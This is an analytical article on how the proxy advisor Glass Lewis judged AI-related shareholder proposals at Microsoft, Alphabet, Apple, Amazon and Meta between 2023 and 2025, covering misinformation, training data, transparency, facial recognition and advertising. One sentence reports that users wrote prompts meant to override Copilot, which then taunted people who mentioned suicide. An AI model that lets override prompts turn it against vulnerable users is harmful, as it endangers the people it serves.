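# Glass Lewis recommendations on AI-related shareholder proposals at major tech companies

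## Glass Lewis and how it judges a shareholder proposal

Glass Lewis is a proxy advisor, a firm that analyses the items on a company's ballot and recommends to investors how to vote. Pension funds and mutual funds hold shares in thousands of companies, and few can study every ballot themselves. Between 2023 and 2025, shareholders at Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple, Amazon and Meta voted on a series of shareholder proposals about artificial intelligence (AI). Glass Lewis backed most of them and opposed a few, using the same method it applies to proposals on any subject, from bitcoin to child safety.

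### From filing to vote

A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor places on the ballot of a company's annual meeting. Filing one requires only a small investment. According to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Microsoft Corporation* (2024), an investor must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year.

A company can leave a proposal off the ballot on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business operations. Companies that wanted to do so usually sent a no-action request, which asked the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to accept the omission. By December 2025 the staff had moved away from giving substantive answers, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Glass Lewis Issues 2026 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025). Glass Lewis then dropped its guidance on no-action requests, keeping only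 the premise that shareholders should have the chance to vote on materially important matters.

Before the meeting, the company files a proxy statement, which includes each proposal still on the ballot and the board's reply. The filer can respond with an exempt solicitation, a public filing that urges other shareholders to vote in favour. Arjuna Capital, a small wealth manager, and the non-profit group Open MIC did this at Microsoft in 2024. The proxy advisors also send their own reports to clients. Glass Lewis calls its report a Proxy Paper. It published the one on Microsoft on 19 November 2024, three weeks before the 10 December meeting, and *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025) on 16 May, three weeks before the 6 June meeting.

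A shareholder proposal at Microsoft passes with a majority of the votes cast, but most shareholder proposals are precatory, or advisory, meaning the board need not act even if they pass. Filers word them as requests because US state law gives the board the power to run the company. Binding proposals are rare in the United States and mostly seek to change a company's bylaws. Glass Lewis says in its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* on shareholder proposals that it will scrutinise binding proposals more closely, because they leave the board no latitude in carrying them out.

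A precatory vote still has some force because Glass Lewis monitors how the board responds. If a proposal wins a majority, Glass Lewis checks whether the company has responded adequately. If it falls short of a majority, Glass Lewis does not necessarily expect the company to act on it, but does expect the company to ask shareholders about the topic and report their views in the next proxy statement. Both Proxy Papers state in the company's profile whether it has failed to respond to a shareholder proposal, and they list no such failure for Microsoft or Alphabet.

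### The firm and its clients

Glass Lewis has operated since 2003 and is based in San Francisco. The firm says in its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* for the United States that it covers more than 30,000 meetings a year in about 100 markets. It says its customers include most of the world's largest pension plans, mutual funds and asset managers, and that they together manage over $40 trillion. That sum does not measure how many votes follow Glass Lewis's advice, which is much harder to establish.

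Glass Lewis's main rival, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), is older and larger. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026), a Georgetown University paper, gives ISS over 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300. These counts come from a 2018 study, so the ratio is a rough guide at best. The usual estimate is that the two firms together hold more than 90% of the US market. ISS dates from 1985 and belongs to Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator. Glass Lewis belongs to Peloton Capital Management, a Canadian private equity firm.

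Glass Lewis's clients can set their own voting policies and have the firm apply them. The recommendations that the press and companies discuss come from the benchmark policy, Glass Lewis's own published voting guidelines, which it revises every year. The firm plans to stop using the benchmark policy as a single house view starting in 2027.

### The order of a Proxy Paper

Glass Lewis opens its analysis of a proposal with a table. For the 2024 Microsoft proposal on AI misinformation, the table gives the request in one sentence, lists Arjuna Capital as the filer, marks the proposal as precatory (non-binding), and shows that a similar proposal received 21.2% support the year before. It also includes Glass Lewis's recommendation and a one-line reason for it.

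The full text of the resolution follows. Below it, two columns summarize the filer's and the board's arguments in a few points each, on which Glass Lewis does not yet comment. The next part is a profile of the filer, Arjuna, which had $458 million under management in March 2024 and 155 clients, most of them wealthy individuals. Eight of Arjuna's proposals came to a vote in the first half of 2023. They averaged 16.4% support, and none won a majority. Glass Lewis draws no conclusion from these figures but includes them for clients who care who filed the proposal.

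Glass Lewis includes a box on financial materiality near the top of its analysis of a proposal. It evaluates social and environmental proposals by how they could affect the company's finances. It uses, among other measures, the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which list the topics likely to matter financially in each industry. Microsoft falls under software and IT services, which has six topics, including data security, intellectual property and systemic risks from technology disruptions. Alphabet falls under internet media, whose topics include advertising standards. Neither list names AI, so anyone who wants to call an AI proposal material has to rely on a related topic, such as intellectual property for a proposal on training data. The topics in the box also describe the company's industry rather than the specific proposal. The six beside the misinformation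 proposal are the same six that appear in Microsoft's general company profile.

The longest part by far deals with controversies and regulation. It runs to more than a dozen pages for the misinformation proposal and covers chatbots that invented newspaper articles, lawsuits over defamation, privacy and copyright, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the EU's AI Act. Much of this concerns companies other than Microsoft, including a passage on hurricane rumours spreading on X and another on a factual error by Alphabet's chatbot Bard in 2023, after which Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value.

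Glass Lewis's 2026 guidelines for the United States partly explain why it cites so many lawsuits and investigations. Glass Lewis says it does not judge whether the allegations in pending lawsuits are true, but considers whether the nature and number of the suits and investigations reflect on the company's risk profile. The number of cases therefore counts as evidence in itself. This is reasonable for an investor, who bears the cost of a lawsuit whether or not it has merit, but it probably makes it easier to build a case for disclosure at a famous company in a much-reported industry than at an obscure one with the same problem.

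Next, the analysts compare the company's disclosure with that of two peers and look at how each board oversees the issue. In the analysis of another Microsoft proposal, on selling AI to oil and gas producers, Glass Lewis links to Meta's page on responsible AI and to the charter of Meta's audit and risk oversight committee. The peer comparison gives analysts an observable way to judge whether a company discloses enough. But if the whole industry discloses little, a company can match its peers and still leave investors poorly informed. The recommendation comes last, with a few paragraphs of argument.

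### Deference to the board, and the way around it

Before discussing Microsoft's AI, Glass Lewis states its default view that directors typically know more about the company than shareholders do, and that the board and management will act in shareholders' interests "absent a suspicion of illegal or unethical conduct". Taken alone, this view would lead Glass Lewis to oppose nearly every proposal on AI, since filers seldom allege anything illegal.

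The guidelines contain a second, more important exception. Glass Lewis leaves day-to-day and policy decisions to the board, including those on social and political issues, and warns shareholders against micromanaging. But it will recommend voting for a proposal if the subject has a clear link to raising shareholder value or reducing risk and the company has addressed the issue inadequately. The guidelines also list kinds of proposal that Glass Lewis generally supports, including those that call for better disclosure of relevant risks where existing disclosure is lacking.

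Glass Lewis can easily support a request for a report while still believing that directors know best, because the request leaves the board free to run its AI business as before and asks it only to describe the risks. In 2024, Glass Lewis backed shareholder proposals at Microsoft on AI misinformation and on training data for a similarly modest reason, that more information could be useful to shareholders.

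The oil and gas proposal also asked for a report, and Glass Lewis opposed it. The filer had argued, among other things, that the business made it harder for Microsoft to keep talented staff. Glass Lewis replied that the filer could point to only two employees who had left, and that wider effects did not look imminent or likely. Microsoft had also published principles under which it sells specialised extraction services only to fossil fuel companies with a net zero target for their own emissions by 2050 or sooner, so Glass Lewis could not see what another report would add. It left open the possibility of supporting a proposal in later years if the management of the issue presented "a clear risk to shareholder value". The proposal failed both conditions because the evidence of financial risk was thin and Glass Lewis already considered Microsoft's disclosure significant. Both conditions require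 judgment. A different analyst could have decided that Microsoft's many existing publications on responsible AI were a sufficient answer to the misinformation proposal, as Microsoft's board did.

Microsoft's 2024 ballot and Alphabet's 2025 ballot give some idea of how much the default matters in practice. They contained eighteen shareholder proposals in total. The boards opposed all of them, and Glass Lewis sided with the boards on eleven.

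| Subject of the proposal, by its title | Glass Lewis in favour | Glass Lewis against |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | 2 |
| Anything else | 3 | 9 |

Five of the seven proposals that Glass Lewis backed asked for disclosure or an outside assessment, and the other two concerned shareholders' voting rights. The sample is small and covers only two meetings, but it suggests that Glass Lewis is selective about which activist proposals it supports. It backed a noticeably larger share of the AI proposals than of the others.

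### Two separate rules on AI

Glass Lewis has written rules on AI in two places, one of which covers shareholder proposals. Glass Lewis' *2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2024) on shareholder proposals introduced the rules on proposals as the volume's only noteworthy revision that year. Glass Lewis believes companies should disclose enough for shareholders to understand broadly how they use AI and whether they took ethical considerations into account. It decides on proposals case by case, looking at the request, the disclosure and oversight of the company and its peers, and any lawsuits, fines, high-profile controversies or other signs of a clear risk to shareholder value. The 2026 version keeps this test and changes little beyond replacing "we" with "the Benchmark Policy".

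The test seems to describe what the analysts were already doing. Glass Lewis published its Microsoft paper in November 2024, before the 2025 voting season that the new guidelines applied to, and the analysis covers much the same factors.

Glass Lewis's other rule, also introduced for 2025, concerns directors, and the list of changes for 2026 has nothing on AI. Glass Lewis now asks every company that develops or uses AI to disclose clearly the board's role in overseeing it, and suggests training directors or appointing some with AI expertise. The company can assign oversight to particular directors, the whole board, a separate committee or an existing one. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), Glass Lewis research published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Meta gave the job to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee. This freedom is relevant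 to any prescriptive proposal, meaning one that tells the board to adopt a particular structure or action, such as a new AI committee.

Glass Lewis generally does not base voting recommendations on a company's AI oversight or disclosure unless there has been a material incident. It will identify the responsible directors, and may recommend votes against them, only if there is evidence that poor oversight or management of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. It is stricter about environmental and social issues in general. At companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US firms, it normally recommends voting against the chair of the governance committee if the company does not disclose the board's role in those issues.

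So Glass Lewis can support an AI proposal without opposing the company's directors. It backs a proposal only if there is a risk and a gap in disclosure, and it opposes a director over AI only if harm has already happened. According to its Proxy Papers, Glass Lewis backed two AI proposals at Microsoft and every director but one, whom it opposed for sitting on too many boards. At Alphabet it opposed three directors for reasons such as attendance, diversity and committee independence, but not AI.

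In the later research, Glass Lewis looks for signs of good oversight, but it also treats AI proposals on a ballot as a possible sign that the company has not sufficiently addressed investors' concerns. This is weak evidence, because the filing threshold is only $2,000 and one determined shareholder can get a proposal on the ballot.

### Conflicts and meetings

Both Proxy Papers carry the same notice of a potential conflict of interest. Since October 2021, an affiliate, Glass Lewis Corporate, has offered US and Canadian companies paid advice on their equity pay plans. Glass Lewis states that it keeps the affiliate strictly separate from its research analysts and that the affiliate's staff had no part in the reports. It tells its institutional clients, through their voting platform or by email, whether Microsoft or Alphabet bought the service, but does not disclose this in the published papers.

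Lux and colleagues draw a common contrast between the two advisors. They criticise ISS for selling consulting to companies whose ballots it judges, and describe Glass Lewis as having no corporate consulting arm. That description may well have been true in 2016, the year of the study they are summarising, but it does not fit the notices of 2024 and 2025. The affiliate's service concerns pay plans, so it bears on AI proposals only indirectly at most, but a company that pays for it is still a customer.

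Glass Lewis also lists its meetings from the past year. It spoke with Microsoft on 8 October 2024 about the board, executive pay and a shareholder proposal, and with the filer of a proposal two days later. For Alphabet, it lists one call with a filer, on 24 February 2025, and none with the company. The lists don't name the filers or identify the proposals discussed, so readers can't tell whether a conversation about AI changed a recommendation. Microsoft and Alphabet also signed up to check the key data in their Proxy Papers for factual errors before publication, without seeing the analysis or recommendations. A company that disagrees with the published paper can send its objections to Glass Lewis's clients through a feedback service in time for them to change their votes.

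## Proposals on AI misinformation and training data

In December 2023, Glass Lewis recommended that Microsoft shareholders vote against Arjuna Capital's request for a report on AI misinformation. When Arjuna requested the report again in December 2024, Glass Lewis recommended voting in favour. Two other proposals appeared on the ballot in both years, and Glass Lewis gave the same advice each time. It supported the one on military weapons and opposed the one on data centres in countries with poor human rights records.

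### Arjuna's request and Microsoft's reply

Arjuna wanted a yearly report on Microsoft's role in spreading misinformation and disinformation (false information spread deliberately) through AI. The report would cover the risks to Microsoft's business and to the public, what the company planned to do about them, and how well its efforts worked. The request concerned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, almost as much as Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and built OpenAI's technology into its AI assistant, Copilot.

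The financial argument depends partly on a US law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which has long protected online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's answer is not another person's post, so the protection may not apply. Glass Lewis cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who reported that experts at a symposium agreed that it does not apply. Volokh suggested that a claimant could win by showing either that the company knew its program was producing a specific libel and did nothing, or that a design flaw had caused the libel. No court had yet tested either theory.

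Arjuna also argued that Microsoft had already faced substantial defamation litigation. The only lawsuit in Glass Lewis's passage on defamation is against OpenAI. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement in an answer to a journalist, who never published the claim.

Microsoft's board replied that the company already had a broad programme against misinformation. In 2022 it had bought Miburo, a company that tracks foreign influence campaigns, and later set up a threat analysis centre. It had joined 19 other companies in an accord against deceptive AI in the 2024 elections. It reported every six months under the EU's code of practice on disinformation and filed similar reports in Australia. The board also pointed to Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published since the 2023 vote.

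In that report, Microsoft explains how it builds generative AI products and decides when to release them. The part on disinformation is mostly about labelling. By the end of 2023, Microsoft was automatically attaching a record of origin to images made with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in several Microsoft products. It had also opened a portal where election candidates could report deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Arjuna objected that many of its questions about safeguards went unanswered in the report.

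### The argument for the report in 2024

Glass Lewis began with the risks of generative AI, a new technology that Microsoft was adding to its consumer and business products while the law was changing. Microsoft had acknowledged such risks in its annual report, warning investors that AI content may be "offensive, illegal, inaccurate, or otherwise harmful" and that lawsuits or regulatory action could follow.

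Glass Lewis did not consider Microsoft unresponsive and called its existing disclosure voluminous. It also found that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta disclosed roughly the same amount on the subject.

Glass Lewis found a lack of evidence that the safeguards work. Investors who know only that Microsoft filters and labels content can't tell how much false content still gets through, so they can't judge the remaining risk. The last part of Arjuna's request, on the effectiveness of Microsoft's efforts, addresses this gap. Glass Lewis did not suggest how to measure effectiveness, which would be difficult because usually only the person who asked a chatbot a question sees the answer.

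Glass Lewis also thought another report would not be especially onerous, because Microsoft already collected and published some of the information. The proposal was precatory, which left the board free to decide much of the content, and it allowed Microsoft to omit proprietary or legally privileged information. Glass Lewis concluded that the report would give shareholders useful information at little expense to the company.

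The case is reasonable, but the point about cost oddly implies that a company can't easily avoid this kind of proposal by disclosing more, because each additional report costs less the more the company already publishes.

The gap in disclosure is also less clear than Glass Lewis suggests. It acknowledged that Microsoft's reports under the EU code contain detailed figures on disinformation, but did not explain why they fell short. In 2025 Glass Lewis applied a looser standard to a child safety proposal at Alphabet, which asked for figures showing whether the company had reduced harm to children. It opposed that proposal because Alphabet already published how many items it had reported, accounts it had acted against and web addresses it had removed from search results, even though those figures don't show how much Alphabet misses. By that standard, Microsoft's figures might have been enough.

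### What explains the reversal

The 2023 proposal received 21.17% of the vote, according to Microsoft's 8-K, the filing in which US companies report voting results. Glass Lewis lists its advice on that proposal beside the result near the end of the 2024 Proxy Paper, but doesn't explain the advice there or mention it in its argument for the new proposal.

Glass Lewis may have thought in 2023 that Microsoft already disclosed enough. If so, its 2024 argument does not explain the change, because Microsoft had published more by then. The other points in the argument probably applied in 2023 as well. The proposal was also advisory then, and Microsoft is unlikely to have had better evidence on its safeguards before it published its first transparency report.

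New events are a more plausible explanation. After the December 2023 meeting, Microsoft investigated reports that Copilot had taunted users who mentioned suicide. It found that some of these users had written prompts designed to override the system, and it strengthened its filters. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to warn that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot, and the EU's AI Act came into force.

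But few of these events were about misinformation, and much of Glass Lewis's most relevant evidence predated the 2023 vote. ChatGPT's invented newspaper articles were reported in April 2023. Walters sued in June, and in July the FTC began investigating whether ChatGPT had harmed people by publishing false information about them. Glass Lewis could have cited all of this in 2023, when it opposed the proposal.

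A better clue is that Glass Lewis supported Arjuna's proposal for a misinformation report at Alphabet in June 2024, six months before the second Microsoft vote. The proposal received 17.61% of the vote, a figure that includes the founders' extra votes. Having supported the request at Alphabet and found that Microsoft disclosed about as much, Glass Lewis would have struggled to justify opposing it at Microsoft.

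The most likely explanation is therefore that Glass Lewis changed its general view of AI risk in the first half of 2024, and that Microsoft's conduct mattered less. This is an inference, because Glass Lewis also lists its 2024 advice at Alphabet without giving a reason.

Arjuna also made its request to Meta in 2024. Meta said in its proxy statement that its board oversaw AI risks, including misinformation, and that it put visible marks and hidden watermarks on realistic images from its AI tools. The two published Proxy Papers do not show what Glass Lewis advised at Meta. In the Microsoft paper, Glass Lewis noted that Meta was the only one of the three companies whose board had explicit responsibility for AI misinformation. That might have counted in Meta's favour, but Glass Lewis did not include board oversight in its final argument at Microsoft.

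### Training data, and a filer with other aims

The 2024 Microsoft ballot also included a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a non-profit that campaigns for smaller government and against "woke" executives. NLPC asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI, what Microsoft did to limit those risks, and how it measured its success in doing so. NLPC was worried about personal information from the web, copyrighted works and confidential material that users give to AI products. It also cited The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, in which the newspaper claims billions of dollars in damages.

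Glass Lewis warned that some proposals from the filer, NLPC, look like ordinary requests for better environmental or social practices but, on closer reading, seem designed to hold companies back. NLPC had brought 24 proposals to a vote in the first half of 2023, with average support of 10.4%. Glass Lewis nevertheless based its recommendation only on the text of the request, which a privacy campaigner could equally have written.

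Microsoft's board replied that the company had already explained where its training data came from: public web pages, licensed material, data from some of its consumer services, synthetic data (text generated by other AI models) and human feedback. The board said Microsoft excluded paywalled pages and complied with websites' requests not to be used for training. In August 2024, the company had announced that it would start training Copilot's models on consumers' data from Copilot, Bing and its news service, and that users could opt out. The board also promised that from 2025 Microsoft would publish a detailed summary of its training content, as the EU's AI Act requires.

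Glass Lewis thought this summary could largely meet NLPC's request, and it found that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all disclosed meaningful information on training data. It still supported the proposal, to encourage Microsoft to make its upcoming disclosures robust.

This is a weaker reason than the one Glass Lewis gave for the misinformation report, where it could name what was missing. It used this vote mainly to put pressure on Microsoft over a document that did not yet exist. It could have made a stronger case by comparing the summary with NLPC's request. Microsoft said one purpose of the summary was to show compliance with copyright holders' wishes. NLPC had also asked about personal data, confidential information and the effectiveness of safeguards, which a list of training sources would not necessarily cover.

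### AI for oil and gas

As You Sow, a non-profit that files proposals on behalf of investors, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of providing AI for new oil and gas production. Its proposals had done better in shareholder votes than those of the other two filers. Its 32 proposals in the first half of 2023 averaged 24.4% support, and one won a majority. Glass Lewis nevertheless opposed the request, mainly because it saw no tangible financial harm to Microsoft and thought the company already disclosed enough.

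As You Sow had evidence that Microsoft's business with the oil and gas industry was large and controversial. An industry study ranked Microsoft first among cloud providers to oil and gas geologists. In 2021, Microsoft employees estimated that a single deal with ExxonMobil could enable emissions equal to 640% of the company's carbon removal target for that year. In September 2024, The Atlantic reported that a whistleblower had complained to the SEC that Microsoft was leaving the climate harm of this work out of its public disclosures.

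Glass Lewis described all of this in its background section, but in its recommendation it discussed only the effects on staff, not the whistleblower's complaint.

Microsoft's board called oil and gas a narrow customer segment and argued that the climate reporting standards it follows do not require a separate report on it. The board also relied on the company's Energy Principles, which set a net zero condition for extraction customers. Employees had pointed out that a customer could meet this condition by announcing a target, without showing progress towards it. The target also had to cover only emissions from the customer's own operations and the energy it bought, not from burning the oil it sold. Glass Lewis reported some of these objections but still counted the principles in Microsoft's favour.

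| Proposal at Microsoft, December 2024 | Microsoft compared with Alphabet and Meta | Gap that Glass Lewis identified | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misinformation | Similar disclosure | Whether the safeguards work | For |
| Training data | Meaningful disclosure at all three | None in particular | For |
| AI for oil and gas | Only Alphabet's Google had ruled out custom AI for extraction | None that another report would usefully fill | Against |

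Comparisons with other companies do not explain Glass Lewis's recommendations. Microsoft looked worst beside a competitor on oil and gas, yet that was the only AI proposal Glass Lewis opposed. However, Google's promise cost it fairly little, since oil and gas brought in less than 1% of Google's cloud revenue in 2019.

The difference is that Glass Lewis required less financial evidence for the proposals on misinformation and training data than for As You Sow's. It faulted As You Sow for showing no tangible harm, but it pointed to no actual loss at Microsoft from misinformation. The $100 billion fall in market value after a chatbot's error was at Alphabet. For misinformation and training data, Glass Lewis accepted legal, regulatory and reputational risks as sufficient.

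The difference in treatment can be defended, because the risks from AI training and output were probably larger and more immediate than those from oil and gas. Microsoft was a defendant in several AI lawsuits, regulators in the United States and Europe were investigating its partnership with OpenAI, and generative AI was spreading through its whole product range. On oil and gas, As You Sow had mainly a complaint to the SEC, criticism in the press and unhappy employees. Still, Glass Lewis asked As You Sow for a kind of proof that it did not ask of Arjuna or NLPC.

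### The data proposals of 2025

NLPC extended its training-data request to Alphabet and other large tech companies in 2025. Glass Lewis again recommended voting in favour at Alphabet, repeating its summary sentence from Microsoft that more disclosure would help shareholders understand how the company manages AI-related risks. Five days after publishing its Alphabet paper, Glass Lewis reissued it with a link to NLPC's public appeal for votes and kept its recommendation.

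Alphabet's board replied that Google keeps an auditable record of all its AI models and applications, including where their data came from and how Google uses it. The board said the record helps Google meet its internal standards and comply with new laws such as the EU's AI Act. The record would make a shareholder report easier to produce, but shareholders learn little from the record unless Alphabet publishes it.

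Glass Lewis listed many legal disputes alongside this reply, some of which directly concern AI training. A group of artists sued Google in April 2024, claiming that it trained its image generator on their work without permission. A judge also let customers pursue a claim that Google's call-centre AI had eavesdropped on them, partly because they had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its models. Other disputes are much less relevant. Google's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas was about location data, private browsing and biometric data, so it shows that mishandling personal data can be expensive but not that Google mishandles training data.

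Amazon faced a similar proposal in 2025. In the part of its reply that Glass Lewis quotes, Amazon said it follows industry best practices in collecting data, designs its products to respect privacy and artists' rights, and signs agreements for data where appropriate. Like Microsoft a year earlier, Amazon pointed to the reports on training data that the EU would require. Neither published Proxy Paper shows what Glass Lewis recommended on the proposals at Amazon and the other companies.

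Glass Lewis's advice on the AI proposals at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting is also uncertain. Responsible Investor's *Glass Lewis backs investor push on AI risks at Microsoft* reports that the firm supported two resolutions due for a vote the following month. This short news item is undated and could equally be from November 2024, when Glass Lewis backed the proposals from Arjuna and NLPC.

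## Proposals on AI transparency, human rights and board oversight

In February 2024, Apple shareholders voted on an AI proposal from an investment fund of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States. The fund asked Apple to publish a report on how it used AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted for the technology. Glass Lewis recommended voting in favour, and the proposal received 37.5% of the votes cast.

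### The union's request at Apple

The AFL-CIO asked Apple only to disclose whatever ethical guidelines it had, not to write new ones, but it argued for this on broader grounds. In the supporting statement, reproduced in *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC* by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the union warned of biased personnel decisions, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and deepfakes, and said AI should not replace professional writers. It also argued that ethical guidelines could prevent costly labour disputes, such as the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and performers. This financial argument suits a film studio better than a phone maker, although Apple also produces films and television.

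Apple first tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but staff of the SEC (2024) refused its no-action request on 3 January. Apple's lawyers had argued that AI was part of virtually every Apple product and that choosing technologies is ordinary business for management. They cited earlier cases where the staff let companies omit proposals on smart electricity meters and fuel cells. They also argued that requiring such a wide-ranging report would micromanage the company. The staff answered in two sentences that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and does not micromanage the company, without explaining why AI differed from smart meters.

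SEC staff reached the same conclusion about a similar proposal at Disney on the same day (Tonkovic, 2024). The decisions meant only that shareholders could vote on the subject, but an AFL-CIO official told ESG Dive that the union was pleased to see AI accepted as a topic for proposals. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal for the first time since 2023. By then the SEC had stopped answering no-action requests.

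In Apple's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the board replied that the company already explained its AI work on its machine learning research website and in design guidelines for app developers. The board also cited Apple's human rights policy and a 2023 civil rights assessment led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. It said the request was so broad that the report would have to cover almost every product, from the Siri assistant to fall detection, and could reveal confidential research. It also considered a report premature while regulators were still writing their rules.

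The board's objection to the proposal's breadth had some merit, because the AFL-CIO did not define AI or identify any use of it at Apple that caused concern. But the proposal let Apple omit proprietary information and choose the level of detail. The board's claim that Apple already disclosed enough is weaker, because the research website and design guidelines mainly serve engineers and developers. The board gave some relevant examples, such as testing Face ID on volunteers of different ages, genders and ethnicities because facial recognition had made more errors on some groups than on others. It did not say whether Apple had any ethical guidelines specifically for AI, although half of the request was about such guidelines.

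Both Glass Lewis and ISS supported the Apple proposal, according to Board Agenda's *US giants face proxy season AI proposals* (2024). Glass Lewis has not published its analysis, but it probably thought Apple disclosed too little. Less than three months earlier, it had opposed the misinformation proposal at Microsoft because it considered Microsoft's disclosure substantial, according to *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cave, O'Brien and Hearon, 2024), a study by the advisory firm FTI Consulting. Apple had been less open than other large tech companies about its plans for generative AI. Candriam, an asset manager that announced its vote in favour, told PRI that Apple's guidelines broadly covered the social issues but did not deal specifically with harm from AI.

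Supporters also included Norges Bank Investment Management and Legal & General Investment Management, Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar thought it unlikely that Vanguard, BlackRock or Berkshire Hathaway had voted in favour. Those three held about a fifth of the stock, so if Stewart was right, close to half of the remaining votes supported the proposal.

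### Votes and withdrawals at other companies

The AFL-CIO made much the same request at Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney and Comcast. At Netflix and Disney it also asked about the board's role in overseeing AI. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) links the choice of media companies to the 2023 strikes, in which AI was a central issue.

Netflix's board called the request too vague and warned that the report could reveal competitively harmful information, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024). The proposal still received 43.3% of the vote, the highest result among the 20 AI votes that Cave and colleagues recorded between January 2023 and June 2024. The proposal at Warner Bros. Discovery received 24.0%. Glass Lewis supported both, so its advice can't explain the gap. It also supported a similar proposal from New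 York City's pension funds at Paramount, which received only 2.4% because one shareholder controlled 77% of the votes.

The AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after the companies promised to disclose more about their use of AI. Its proposal at Netflix went to a vote and failed, though it came within seven percentage points of a majority. In March 2024, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian non-profit that represents investors, withdrew a similar request at the health insurer UnitedHealth after the company promised a report. In May, UnitedHealth published a section on its uses of AI, who governed them and an independent assessment of its programme.

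Cave and colleagues suggest that the three companies settled because they expected high support. This is plausible for Disney, which tried to exclude the proposal before negotiating and held its meeting five weeks after Apple's vote. It is less convincing for Comcast, where executives and directors held 34% of the voting power and had less to fear from a vote.

### Surveillance and facial recognition at Amazon

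Investors were asking Amazon about the human rights effects of AI well before ChatGPT was released. Since 2019, Harrington Investments, a socially responsible investment manager, has repeatedly asked for an independent study of whether Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, threatens privacy or civil rights and unfairly targets certain people.

The American Baptist Home Mission Society made a broader request for an outside report on Amazon's customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who buys its technology and how they use it. The report would examine whether customers' use of Amazon's surveillance, computer vision or cloud storage products contributes to human rights violations. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Big Tech & Human Rights* (2024) gives two examples used to support the proposal: police use of footage from Ring doorbells, and Project Nimbus, Amazon's technology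 contract with Israel. FTI counts this as an AI proposal, although only part of it concerns AI.

Glass Lewis supported both requests in 2023 and 2024. Its analyses of them are not public, but in its 2025 report on Alphabet, Glass Lewis says companies should evaluate the risks their human rights practices pose to shareholder value. It argues that allegations of abuse can, at a minimum, damage a company's reputation. This reasoning would apply easily to Amazon, whose products the police use. Yet at Alphabet in 2025, Glass Lewis opposed a proposal for a third-party report on due diligence in conflict zones, which sounds similar to the one it had backed at Amazon.

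Amazon had already introduced a temporary moratorium on facial recognition sales, but supporters of the due diligence proposal considered this insufficient. More generally, Cave and colleagues found that boards answered AI proposals by citing their human rights commitments and existing policies. Such answers only partly address the requests at Amazon, because a policy describes what the company intends, and the filers wanted an outside check on how customers use the products.

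Glass Lewis recommended voting for every proposal in the table below.

| Subject | Company | Filer | Support in 2023 | Support in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | Amazon | American Baptist Home Mission Society | 34.2% | 16.8% |
| Facial recognition | Amazon | Harrington Investments | 37.5% | 19.1% |
| Targeted advertising | Meta | Mercy Investment Services | 17.0% | 14.5% |
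| Targeted advertising | Alphabet | SHARE | 18.0% | 18.6% |

Support at Amazon fell by about half in a year, although Glass Lewis's advice stayed the same.

Glass Lewis had backed all six of the AI proposals that FTI lists at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in spring 2023, so it was not new to AI risk when it changed its mind on misinformation at Microsoft in 2024. The change probably concerned generative AI, or misinformation in particular.

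### Targeted advertising at Meta and Alphabet

Mercy Investment Services, a faith-based investor, asked Meta for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Advertising brought in more than 98% of Facebook's revenue in 2022. Meta was fined $5 billion by the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 and $1.3 billion in the EU in 2023 for privacy violations. Mercy argued that the assessment would be fairly easy because the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, already required Meta to collect much of the data, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. Meta's board recommended voting against the proposal. Glass Lewis supported it in both years, and later made a similar argument about cost at Microsoft.

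SHARE made almost the same request at Alphabet. Cave and colleagues mistakenly place SHARE's advertising proposals at Apple in their text, but their table lists them at Alphabet. In its 2025 Alphabet report, Glass Lewis names SHARE as the lead filer's representative and gives the same 18.6% result for the previous year.

By 2025, SHARE was acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It argued that Google's algorithms decide which advertisements people see and can worsen discrimination. It also pointed out that in one quarter Google had announced more than 30 features and products to help advertisers use AI, without showing how it had checked their effects on human rights.

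Alphabet's board replied that its human rights programme advises product teams and that its audit committee oversees these risks. In the United States and Canada, Google does not let employers, landlords or lenders target advertisements by gender, age, parental or marital status, or postcode. Its ban on personalised advertising based on sensitive categories applies everywhere. Advertisers can also review material generated by Google's AI before using it.

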